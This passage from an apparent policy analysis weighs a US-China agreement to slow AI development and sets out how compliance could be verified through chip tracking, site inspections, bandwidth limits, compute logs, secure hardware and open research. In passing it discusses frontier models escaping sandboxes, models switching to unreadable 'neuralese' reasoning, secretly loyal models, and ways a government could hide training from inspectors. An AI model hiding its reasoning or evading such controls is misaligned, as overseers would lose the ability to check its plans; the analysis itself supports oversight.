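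Slowing down alone may also hurt Washington less than the table implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They distil American models and adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, so a US slowdown would leave them less to copy. If following saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies held each finished model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

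Restricting compute would shrink the American lead by less than the size of the cut suggests, because each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. If every step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its compute would fall behind by less than a third of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone and stay ahead. This seems plausible for a modest slowdown. In a long one, Chinese developers would run out of American work to copy, but they would still advance through their own research and eventually pass American developers who had stopped advancing.

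In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, dismisses as "complete BS" the common belief that China would carry on if America slowed. Beijing's public statements neither confirm nor rule out that it would slow too. An American president would take a considerable risk by testing this with a long pause, but little risk with a short one.

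### What Washington would gain and lose

American officials have several reasons to want a slowdown. They worry about losing control of AI agents, and Bessent has named uncontrollable agents and attacks by non-state hackers as subjects for the dialogue. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September talks that the recent incidents made it urgent to discuss loss of control there. Cyberattacks are already a political problem. Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump has replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages.

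Data centres are also unpopular with the public, and roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building them in a New York Times/Siena poll cited by the Brussels Times. Local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Most of this opposition is about electricity bills, noise and pollution, so a government could answer some of it by moving data centres or making companies pay more. A few politicians want much more, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

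A slowdown could also save money. The largest data-centre companies have issued more than $350 billion in bonds this year, and they pay higher interest than other borrowers with good credit ratings. Meanwhile, Chinese competitors charge very little. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models differ in quality, but the 36-fold price difference is one reason American companies might welcome a less expensive race. The Brussels Times concludes that a slowdown confined to American companies would handicap them, while one that also bound China would preserve the American lead.

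Washington's main reason to refuse is that an agreement could endanger its lead in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance", a description that Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes and disputes. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Some Democrats agree about the race. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer has said that if America falls behind China in AI, it will fall behind everywhere. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen he still described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.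 Officials who think this way believe that giving up part of the lead would make the country less safe, so they would need to see a treaty that did this as preventing a very large danger.

### What Beijing would gain and lose

Chinese officials worry about some of the same dangers. Besides the safety framework, China's cyberspace regulator called on 1 September for vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Officials have also discussed with companies whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. China's AI companies are short of computing power and under pressure to raise money, and a slower race might ease both problems. A slowdown would also restrain the United States, which is currently the country most likely to build superintelligence first.

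The risk of domestic unrest gives Beijing reasons both to accept a slowdown and to refuse one. Fast automation could put many people out of work in a country whose leaders fear disorder, and a slowdown would delay those job losses. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Communist Party also sees AI as a means of managing society and strengthening the state. A slowdown would delay these uses as well.

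One reason for Beijing to refuse is the expectation that China will catch up. The Brussels Times argues that Chinese developers seem to be closing the gap, and that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. China can also connect data centres to the grid without the political fights that delay American projects. A slowdown now would limit AI development just as these advantages began to matter.

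This argument may be too optimistic about China. Electricity is of limited use to a country that lacks chips, and Bessent believes Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in Hindustan Times, says that the American lead was widening even before the latest controls, and that those controls are already slowing Chinese progress, according to a Reuters report. But other officials in the same administration warn that Chinese companies are quickly closing the gap, according to Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands*. Beijing's own forecast matters more for the negotiations than the correct one, because a government that expects to be stronger in three years has a reason to wait.

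Beijing also distrusts the proposal because of its source. Amodei's essay pairs pacing with measures to preserve the American lead, and Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a package by its effects on competition as well as on safety. The state newspaper Global Times called the proposal a Cold War playbook. On 28 September, foreign-ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

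### Three deals seen from both capitals

Even if both governments wanted a slowdown, they would have to decide who would be ahead when it ended. Suppose the American lead is seven months at today's pace.

The two governments could freeze the gap by slowing AI development in both countries to half speed. Washington would keep its lead and gain time to work on safety. The deal would be less attractive to Beijing, because Chinese developers would need 14 months to reach today's American level and China would be promising to stay in second place for as long as the agreement lasted.

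Alternatively, the United States could pause until China caught up, after which both would advance together. Beijing would get equality without having to compete for it, but Washington would give up an advantage it has spent years protecting with export controls and have less to bargain with if China later demanded more.

A compromise would let China gain three and a half months on the United States before both countries moved at the same speed. Washington would still be ahead, though with little room for error if China cheated, and Beijing would be close enough to hope to overtake it once the limits ended.

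Whether any of these deals is possible depends on what each government expects to happen without one. Suppose Washington expects its lead to grow to eight months if the race continues, Beijing expects that lead to shrink to one, and each would accept a result two months worse than it expects in return for a safer world. Washington would then accept any deal that left it at least six months ahead, and Beijing any deal that left the Americans at most three months ahead, so no deal would satisfy both. If fear of AI made each government willing to give up five months for safety, Washington would accept a lead of three months or more and Beijing a lead of six months or less, creating a bargaining range of three to six months.

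| Deal | American lead afterwards | If safety is worth two months to each | If safety is worth five months to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gap | 7 months | Only Washington accepts | Only Washington accepts |
| Let it close | 0 months | Only Beijing accepts | Only Beijing accepts |
| Split the difference | 3.5 months | Neither accepts | Both accept |

The same reasoning can be written as a formula. If there is no deal, Washington expects an American lead of *w* months and Beijing expects an American lead of *b* months, where *b* is negative if Beijing expects China to lead. If safety is worth *s* months to each government, a deal is possible only when *w* − *b* is no greater than 2*s*, which means their disagreement about the lead must be no larger than the total value they place on safety. The numbers in the example are invented, and real governments do not reduce their interests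 to months. But the example shows why a compromise can fail even when both sides prefer a safer world, and why two confident governments are harder to bring together than two worried ones.

Washington could also offer, for example, chips or access to American models in return for a longer lead, and Beijing could offer tariff cuts or purchases of American goods. Such offers help only if each side gives up something it values less than the other does. Chips are difficult to offer because they also help China catch up.

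### Friedman's objection to Plan A

Plan A would let China close the gap by offering it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. Dave Friedman argues that these concessions are the ones most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would avoid this problem, but Beijing would see it as containment enforced by technology. He therefore says Plan A confuses a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe with a bargain that both sides have reasons to keep.

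He also doubts that a lack of understanding of superintelligence explains why Chinese leaders disagree with Plan A. They might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a system that exposed their research and limited their military. The American president could not put the plan into effect by order alone, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, the courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

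Plan A gives its scenario only a 3–15% chance of happening, with estimates varying by author. Friedman credits the honesty of these estimates but objects that a scenario meant to test a policy should not assume the political change the policy depends on. This objection is weaker against Plan A as a recommendation, because a government can prepare for an agreement that is unlikely today but might become possible after a crisis.

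A defender of the scenario could also say that Washington's present refusal is weak evidence of what it would accept in 2029, when the scenario's deal is made. If Washington were afraid enough, it would accept even the loss of its whole lead, because a lead in building something it could not control would be of little use. Under the arithmetic above, it would agree if it expected an eight-month lead but thought safety was worth eight months or more.

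The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence so far of how the two governments respond to alarm, and it partly supports each side of this dispute. Within about ten weeks they had agreed on an incident channel, although they had already planned a dialogue in May. They did not move towards limits. But a breach of one company's systems is a weak test of what they would do after a worse accident, and by then it might be too late to build the necessary institutions. Friedman's warning about those institutions is therefore harder to answer than his point about concessions, because a frightened government can change its aims much faster than it can put inspectors and laws in place.

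He would start with smaller steps: notifying each other of certain events, allowing limited access to declared civilian data centres, jointly testing for specific catastrophic abilities, and conditionally relaxing some export controls. Each side could reverse its concessions if the other broke its commitments. Plan A might then be a long-term goal. This approach carries less political risk, but it is slow, and people who expect AI to automate its own research by 2028 think little time is left.

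### The threat of throttling

Washington could make the absence of a deal worse for China instead of offering it better terms. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Eighteen months earlier, they had emphasised cooperation in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), proposing that both governments back a single leading laboratory.

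Washington can already slow Chinese AI by restricting chip sales, stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres, and acting against distillation. A credible threat to do more would make Beijing expect to be further behind without a deal. Suppose, in the earlier example, that Beijing came to expect an American lead of five months instead of one. With safety worth two months, it would now accept a deal that left the Americans up to seven months ahead. But the threat would probably make Washington more confident too. If Washington now expected a nine-month lead, it would insist on at least seven months, and the only deal both sides would accept would be to freeze the gap there. A threat therefore makes agreement more likely only if it changes Beijing's forecast by more than it changes Washington's.

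The threat would also bring the two sides to the deal Beijing likes least. Goldstein and Salib themselves assume that China will refuse permanent second place, so the threat would probably have to come with a promise of a smaller gap later. Otherwise Beijing might sign under pressure and then look for a way out.

Threats of this kind also weaken with use. Washington can offer to withhold a new restriction, or to lift an old one, only if it is prepared to let China have the chips. In November it tightened the rules without asking for a slowdown in return. Chinese companies, meanwhile, are building up their own supply and have ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia may sell them under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has said that if America does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".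 The threat is probably stronger now than it will be in a few years.

Beijing can retaliate, too. China dominates the processing of rare-earth minerals, which many industries need, and Bessent warned in June that the United States would respond to any attempt to "weaponise supply chains". An exchange of threats could hurt both economies and anger both governments before it made either more willing to slow down. But Washington already uses export controls for other purposes, and offering to relax some of them in return for limits it can check would at least give Beijing a reason to negotiate, which it lacks under the present policy.

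### Safety work in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes leaving limits aside for now and pursuing "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two governments share some of what they learn.

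Washington and Beijing could exchange information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. Sharing tests is delicate because a test for a dangerous ability may help someone build it. Sheehan favors techniques that add much more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

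In Sheehan's judgement, China has created a detailed system for registering and testing AI models over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. He thinks Americans could learn from the way China's regulators and technical experts write and update its standards, though he does not want them to copy its controls on speech.

The approach fits the incentives in the two-by-two table because it includes only measures that each government would want to take even if the other did nothing. Neither government loses by going first or gains much by cheating. The approach also requires little trust, because if a Chinese official claimed to take a risk seriously, an American counterpart could ask detailed questions to find out whether the Chinese government had studied the problem. Each side would then have less reason to assume the worst about the other.

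However, parallel work cannot solve the dilemma. Slowing down is the one safety measure that makes a country lose its position if its rival does not follow, so governments that take only the steps they would take anyway will not slow down. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and that the two countries might then have to adapt quickly. People who want a slowdown soon can still support his approach, because officials who have compared tests for two years will find it easier to agree on a threshold than officials who have never met.

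Sheehan and the supporters of a bargain disagree more sharply about chips. He insists that the dialogue must not become a way for China to trade safety concessions for looser export controls, and he would walk away if that were all Beijing wanted. He argues that safety research requires sustained effort, which a half-hearted concession will not produce. This is convincing for research, where a reluctant partner can take part without making a real effort, but less convincing for a limit on compute, which a reluctant partner can still obey. Arms-control agreements have often bound governments that had no enthusiasm for them.

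### Obstacles of trust and of relative power

Some of the obstacles to an agreement come from distrust, and better verification can reduce them. If each government could see everything that happened in the other's data centres and laboratories, neither could cheat in secret, so a promise to slow down would be credible. The incident channel would work better, because a government that received a warning could check it. Both governments would also have much less reason to fear that inspectors were spies, since the inspectors would have nothing left to discover.

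The dispute over the final gap would remain. Washington would still want to stay ahead, Beijing would refuse permanent second place, and both would have to decide who sets the capability thresholds and what happens to export controls. Friedman writes that verification cannot create a bargaining range if one side finds the distribution of benefits unacceptable. Only a change in what the governments expect or want can create one: a frightening accident, a shift in the race that both can see, or compensation large enough to make a smaller lead or a longer wait worthwhile.

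Each side may also doubt that the other will keep a deal over time. Chinese leaders might trust this American president to keep it but fear that the next one would not, particularly after the Geneva channel ended with the Biden administration. Americans might accept a smaller lead today but expect a stronger China to ask for new terms in five years. Data-centre monitors cannot reveal the intentions of a future government. Negotiators can reduce the problem by making concessions in small steps, so that neither side gives up much before seeing the other keep its commitments.

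Neither government is well organised to negotiate, even if these obstacles shrink. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both capitals. In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models, but it cannot stop a release, and companies work with it voluntarily. The White House forced out a new CAISI director four days into the job in April, and officials reportedly told the centre in June to pause publication of its evaluations. The security agencies have more power but less experience with AI models. China has at least seven ministries, agencies and military bodies with an interest in the subject, but no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Asia Society therefore expects at least a year or two of work to produce a loose set of technical and political channels rather than a single treaty.

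The two governments could begin with subjects that barely affect the balance of power. Zhao suggests incident reports, uncontrollable agents and misuse by hackers. Reddy adds common methods for testing models and identity checks for users of the most powerful cyber tools. A shared definition of a serious incident would be a useful early result, because the channel that Trump and Xi approved in September can do little without one. None of these steps would require either country to train a smaller model, so success with them would be weak evidence that the two could agree on a slowdown.

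## Checking that both sides comply

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to sign an agreement unless it can catch the other cheating. Plan A includes one of the fullest procedures for this, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent. Other proposals also include checking the declarations against chipmakers' records and searching for anything a government has left out.

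| Step | What it can detect | What the host reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and data centres | Nothing alone, but it gives inspectors figures to test | Size and location of its computing power | Possible now |
| Compare with production and sales records | Chips missing from the declaration | Customers, orders and factory output | Possible now for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
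| Count and audit sites | False counts, hidden rooms, removed chips | Layout and equipment | Possible now, with physical access |
| Confine large training runs to audited clusters | Large runs anywhere else, if inspectors can recognise them | Who is training, where and when | Rule possible now, enforcement depends on the next step |
| Check what clusters are doing | Secret training, unapproved models | Possibly code, methods and customer data | Possible now with very open access, otherwise needs development |
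| Use intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared sites and projects | Whatever the sources know | Possible now, with uncertain coverage |

Most of these steps need little more than physical access and good records. It is much harder to find out what a cluster is computing without learning its owner's secrets.

### Declarations and chip records

A useful declaration would list every AI chip above an agreed performance, with its model, owner and location. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. A declaration still makes inspectors' work easier, because a large cluster missing from the list is itself a breach, and they don't need to prove what its owner was using it for.

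Each government would be giving its rival a map of its computing infrastructure, which the rival could use to choose targets in a war. If Beijing declared smuggled chips, it would also confirm large violations of American export law. Washington might have to promise not to punish the chips' owners, because otherwise Beijing would have a strong reason not to declare them.

Inspectors would then compare the declaration with the records of the companies that make and sell chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the leading producers hand over detailed accounts of their production and sales. This is practical because the supply chain is narrow. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations. Suppose the records show that a country has received a million chips, and the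 country can document that 30,000 have broken. If it declares 950,000, inspectors need an explanation for the other 20,000.

Sales records are weaker evidence for chips that have changed hands, because they list the first buyer, not the current owner. American inspectors would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips, since Beijing could otherwise report false production figures. For chips already in circulation, Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting with police work, intelligence, monitoring of power consumption, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect site.

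Verification relies on tracking chips more than on searching for secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this because hidden buildings may be difficult to find and developers are getting better at making many separate sites work as one. The supply chain has to be secure, though. If smugglers can divert new chips before anyone registers them, the count will be wrong from the start.

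### Counting chips at the sites

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras so that no chips left unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that cameras would help protect the monitoring equipment, and that checks could help ensure nobody builds a data centre with hidden rooms for undeclared chips. The host would reveal the site's layout and hardware, but no one would need to read its code.

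Nuclear arms control provides a precedent. According to AI Frontiers, American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand for more than two decades. Counting chips is similar, but the comparison is weaker for the later steps, because an inspector who reads a company's training code may learn how to build better AI, a risk that can be avoided when counting warheads.

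Chips could also report their own location, which would reduce the need for visits. Several servers in known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, whatever answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. The method would reveal only a general location, but it needs either new chips or an extra processor beside each old one.

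Classified sites are a more serious gap. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objects that inspectors will never see a classified site and that security agencies will resist giving up control. Another replies that chip tracking could ensure that such sites hold too few chips to matter. This is a good answer if the count is accurate, because chips in a secret military facility would still be missing from the civilian total. The parties might allow each other a small number of uninspected military chips, but they would first have to agree how many are harmless.

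### How to tell training from serving customers

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the parties can confine large training runs to a few clusters and watch those closely. Plan A would divide data centres into two kinds. Inference centres would serve customers, using only models on an approved list. Research and development centres would train new models and run experiments, and any AI systems that help with AI research would also have to run there. Companies would still own and operate both kinds, with American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices at the research sites.

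This division is useful only if inspectors can recognise training in a centre whose operator says it serves customers. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, whereas a model answering a customer usually sends out only a small amount of text. The two activities can therefore produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. Measuring these patterns exposes very little sensitive information, but Scher and Thiergart think power use and similar measures would probably be unreliable against a government trying to disguise its work. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the patterns each kind of work produces on that cluster.

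A more promising method limits the data that can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that have fast connections to each other but a very narrow connection to everything else. A full set of adjustments to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte. Sending it through a link that carries 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, while a long written answer would pass in a fraction of a second. Inspectors would need physical access to install and guard the limits, but they would not need to see any code. The method would require only minor changes to existing technology.

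The limit would slow training across groups but not prevent it, because some newer methods share compressed adjustments much less often. It would also be awkward for video generation services, which need to send far more data than text services do. Training has also become harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and then trains it on the results, so much of the work looks just like serving customers.

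Inspectors could therefore ask for a record of everything the chips do. In this approach, called compute accounting, the owner logs each job and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors test the log by repeating a random sample of the jobs and comparing the results. If one log entry in 1,000 is false and a false entry always fails the test, inspectors who repeat 5,000 jobs have about a 0.7% chance (0.999^5000) of missing every false entry. Inspectors can therefore check a very large log with a small sample, but the host must let the inspectors' computers process its code and data.

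*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system meant to keep this material secret. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing through them. The host would store the data, and the verifier would receive only hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal its contents. Later the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the host would have to load the matching data into computers cut off from all outside networks. These computers would check the data and release only an answer in a form both sides had agreed on in advance, such as whether an approved model had produced it.

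The design uses existing kinds of components and could, in principle, fit into today's data centres. Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to deploy and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It would need guards and cameras, because he does not trust seals alone to stop a capable government from tampering with the equipment.

Cankaya also discusses false alarms, which could damage an agreement even if nobody cheated. A hash might fail to match because of a secret training run, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed a single bit. If a government treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it accepted every excuse, a cheater could blame the equipment. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its usual errors, and agreeing on increasingly intrusive investigations for mismatches that remain unexplained.

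Nobody has yet shown that such a system works well enough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers unplugging the cables between racks of chips, limiting bandwidth, periodically erasing memory to destroy hidden training progress, and recomputing a sample of outputs. To be effective, these measures would have to include a memory wipe every few minutes and reduce the capacity for secret communication to below 0.01%. The post's author knows of no prototype that meets these requirements. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is more hopeful, but Amodo builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the answer. In its own initial test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped.

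AI Frontiers argues that governments need not wait for these inventions. Under its "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could question employees and use AI systems to search the records for signs of a breach. The information already exists, because companies log their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could also enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as limits on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised. The proposal seems technically sound for the sites that inspectors can enter, but it would expose almost everything a company knows.

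### What secure hardware could add

Special hardware could enforce some rules with less human access. One proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), places a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor can save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner declared, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. A protective enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

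Trusted execution environments could help with testing models. These are protected parts of a chip that run only code both parties have approved, without showing either party the other's data. The Americans could then test a Chinese model without seeing its parameters, and without the Chinese seeing the test questions. Some Nvidia chips already have a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

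Cankaya is more sceptical of secure chips in general because an inspector cannot look inside a modern processor and prove that nobody has altered it. In his design, each side relies on processors it made itself, and several simple devices from different suppliers check one another's results. He would replace the sealed computers with zero-knowledge proofs if these became practical. Such a proof shows mathematically, without revealing the private data, that a computer performed a calculation correctly, but producing one for a large AI model currently takes far too much computing power.

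How soon all this could be ready depends mainly on how hard governments try. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years. One way would be to install specialised verification devices in the data centres and build a separate facility, which both sides have checked, to process confidential data. According to the report, the prospects are much worse for small AI devices in weapons, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles.

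Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. They think that tamper-resistant controls on the chips, besides protecting secrets, would later permit more kinds of safe use with fewer inspections. Without such controls, inspectors who could not tell a harmless job from a forbidden one would probably have to prohibit both.

### How large an undeclared cluster matters

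Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Delays in moving data mean that the chips do useful work at only 40% of that speed, and the training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is about 35 times the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24, which the cluster would pass on its third day. It is about nine times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, and 1.6 times the estimate for GPT-4. But it is 7% of the speculative estimate for Grok 4, so the cluster would need about four years to match that run. The table uses the same assumptions to show how many chips a secret project would need.

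| Training run | Estimated compute | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's upper limit | 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,160 | 320 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6,100 | 1,700 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 40,000 |

Inspectors enforcing the MIRI limit would therefore have to find a site with a few hundred chips, or about 80 if it could run undisturbed for a year. The draft's limit of 16 undeclared chips is well below that. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or nearly two at full speed. If an agreement prohibited only runs as large as Grok 4's, inspectors could focus on hidden sites with tens of thousands of chips, but they would have to look for smaller sites as algorithms became more efficient.

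A hidden project could also spread its chips over several places. Five clusters of 16 chips would provide the 80 needed for a year-long run, if their owner could connect them well enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The total number of missing chips then matters more than the size of the largest building.

That total will never be exact. A 1% error in counting the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents is 171,000, more than a secret training run on the scale of Grok 4 would need. The AI Futures Project optimistically estimates that only 0.1% of the world's compute might remain unmonitored, or about 17,000 chips today. A government that controlled all of them could exceed the MIRI limit in less than two days but would need more than two years to match Grok 4. Even an excellent count could not rule out small violations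 of a low limit, although it could make a secret project at the frontier very slow.

The logs at declared sites would also have to be accurate enough to catch a violation that uses less than 3% of a site's chip-hours. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 700,000 of them. Limiting connections would not be enough under the MIRI draft, because a single group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

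### Finding what nobody declared

*Verification for International AI Governance* lists as a main difficulty of verification that negative claims are harder to prove than to disprove. Inspectors could show that a declaration is false by finding one hidden cluster, but they could never prove that it is complete, however many clean inspections they made. Each government would therefore continue to rely on its own intelligence services, which do not need the other's permission.

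Satellite and infrared images can show large buildings, power lines and waste heat, and social media and local news may reveal unexplained construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* presents such methods as most useful when combined with inspections, since an image can reveal a suspicious building but not what is inside. Large sites are much easier to find this way than small ones. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a cluster of 10,000 draws 14 megawatts, but one of 290 draws about 0.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit near the frontier but would do little to enforce one of 10^24.

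People are a better source of information on small projects. Somebody has to buy the chips, maintain them and write the training code, and any of these people might talk. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, because they have a strong precedent and can test claims about chips, models and research. These methods need no new technology, but people who speak need legal protection. Without it, an engineer who reported a secret national project to a rival country's inspectors might be charged with treason, and foreign inspectors would struggle to protect anyone in an authoritarian state.

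Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. If a hidden site had a 50% chance of evading each of four independent methods for a year, it would have only about a 6% chance of evading all four. Real methods are less independent, because a competent government would try to hide from all of them at once. Even so, a single convincing discovery by any method would be enough to expose the site.

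### Plan A's demand for open research

Chip counts and workload checks can show how much a company is computing and whether it is training a model, but not whether a new method makes models harder to control or whether a company has trained a model to secretly serve its owners. Plan A would therefore make nearly all AI research public. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains how this "total research transparency" would work.

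Each research centre would keep its information in separate databases. One would hold the models' parameters, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items, and no human could look inside it directly. Another would hold code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. Anyone could request material from it, and everything that left the centre would enter a public record. Outsiders could also buy computing time and experiment on unfinished models, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

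To protect the parameters, the centre would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, someone could still copy out a one-terabyte model in less than 12 days, so the limit alone could not prevent theft. The public record would have to make a stolen model noticeable among the permitted data. Companies would also have to log some of their customers' more dangerous uses, such as building robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics.

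The supplement illustrates the advantage with "neuralese", machine reasoning that humans cannot read. Many researchers want models to reason in ordinary language so that people can check the models' plans, but a company might get ahead by switching to neuralese. A chip inspector would see only an ordinary training run. If research were public, competitors and independent scientists would see the change and could object. The company would also have less reason to switch, because its rivals could copy any improvement.

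The security objection is that hidden projects could read the research too. The supplement's very rough estimates are that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% under a filtered system in which researchers work inside a secure boundary and auditors publish edited reports, and 14% if researchers could not leave or communicate at all. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that companies would have to publish new algorithms before the governments decided which ones were too dangerous to use, so a government that left the agreement could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once.

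The supplement says that leaks would help covert projects, but that bad regulation is a greater danger. If research were secret, a few officials would have to rely on experts from the companies they were regulating, whereas thousands of people could find mistakes in a company's safety claims if research were open. Plan A's limits on new algorithms would also leave fewer dangerous ones to leak.

If the estimates are about right, leakage under full openness would be only 20 percentage points higher than under the filtered system, which might be acceptable in exchange for public scrutiny. However, the supplement acknowledges that the people who made the estimates are not security experts. An average can also be misleading, because a single banned technique might allow a decisive advance. Forethought's objection therefore remains strong even if the percentages are correct. Openness might also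 discourage companies from running tests that could embarrass them, and the supplement predicts opposition from leading companies and much of the US executive branch.

### When openness threatens security

According to Gan, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A deal is possible only if the openness a verifier needs to detect cheating (*v*) is no greater than the openness the host can safely allow (*h*). If *v* is greater, the two governments may both want the limits and intend to keep them, yet be unable to agree on inspections.

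For AI, *v* may be high because software is easy to disguise, and *h* may be low because the same clusters serve companies, spies and armed forces. Inspectors might learn where to aim a missile, how to attack a network or how to train a better model. American companies probably have more valuable training methods to lose, while inspections in China would reveal smuggled chips and the true size of a computing industry about which little is public. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not this security risk, so it may make agreement look easier than it is.

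Sealed computers, hashes and a jointly checked data centre would reduce *v*, because inspectors could check compliance without seeing the underlying material. AI Frontiers argues that the host has less to lose than it thinks. Employees move between companies and publish their work, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks, so inspectors would learn little that a determined rival could not get in other ways. This is plausible for general methods but less convincing for military uses or the defences of a particular site. A government may also prefer the risk of theft to knowingly revealing its secrets.

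The choice of limit also affects how much the parties have to reveal. A ban on all large-scale AI research and development would leave inspectors no permitted training runs to examine. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* notes that declarations and physical inspections could enforce such a ban without digital access to the clusters. A government that cares most about secrecy might find a complete halt easier to accept than a gradual slowdown, even though a halt would mean giving up more of the technology's benefits.

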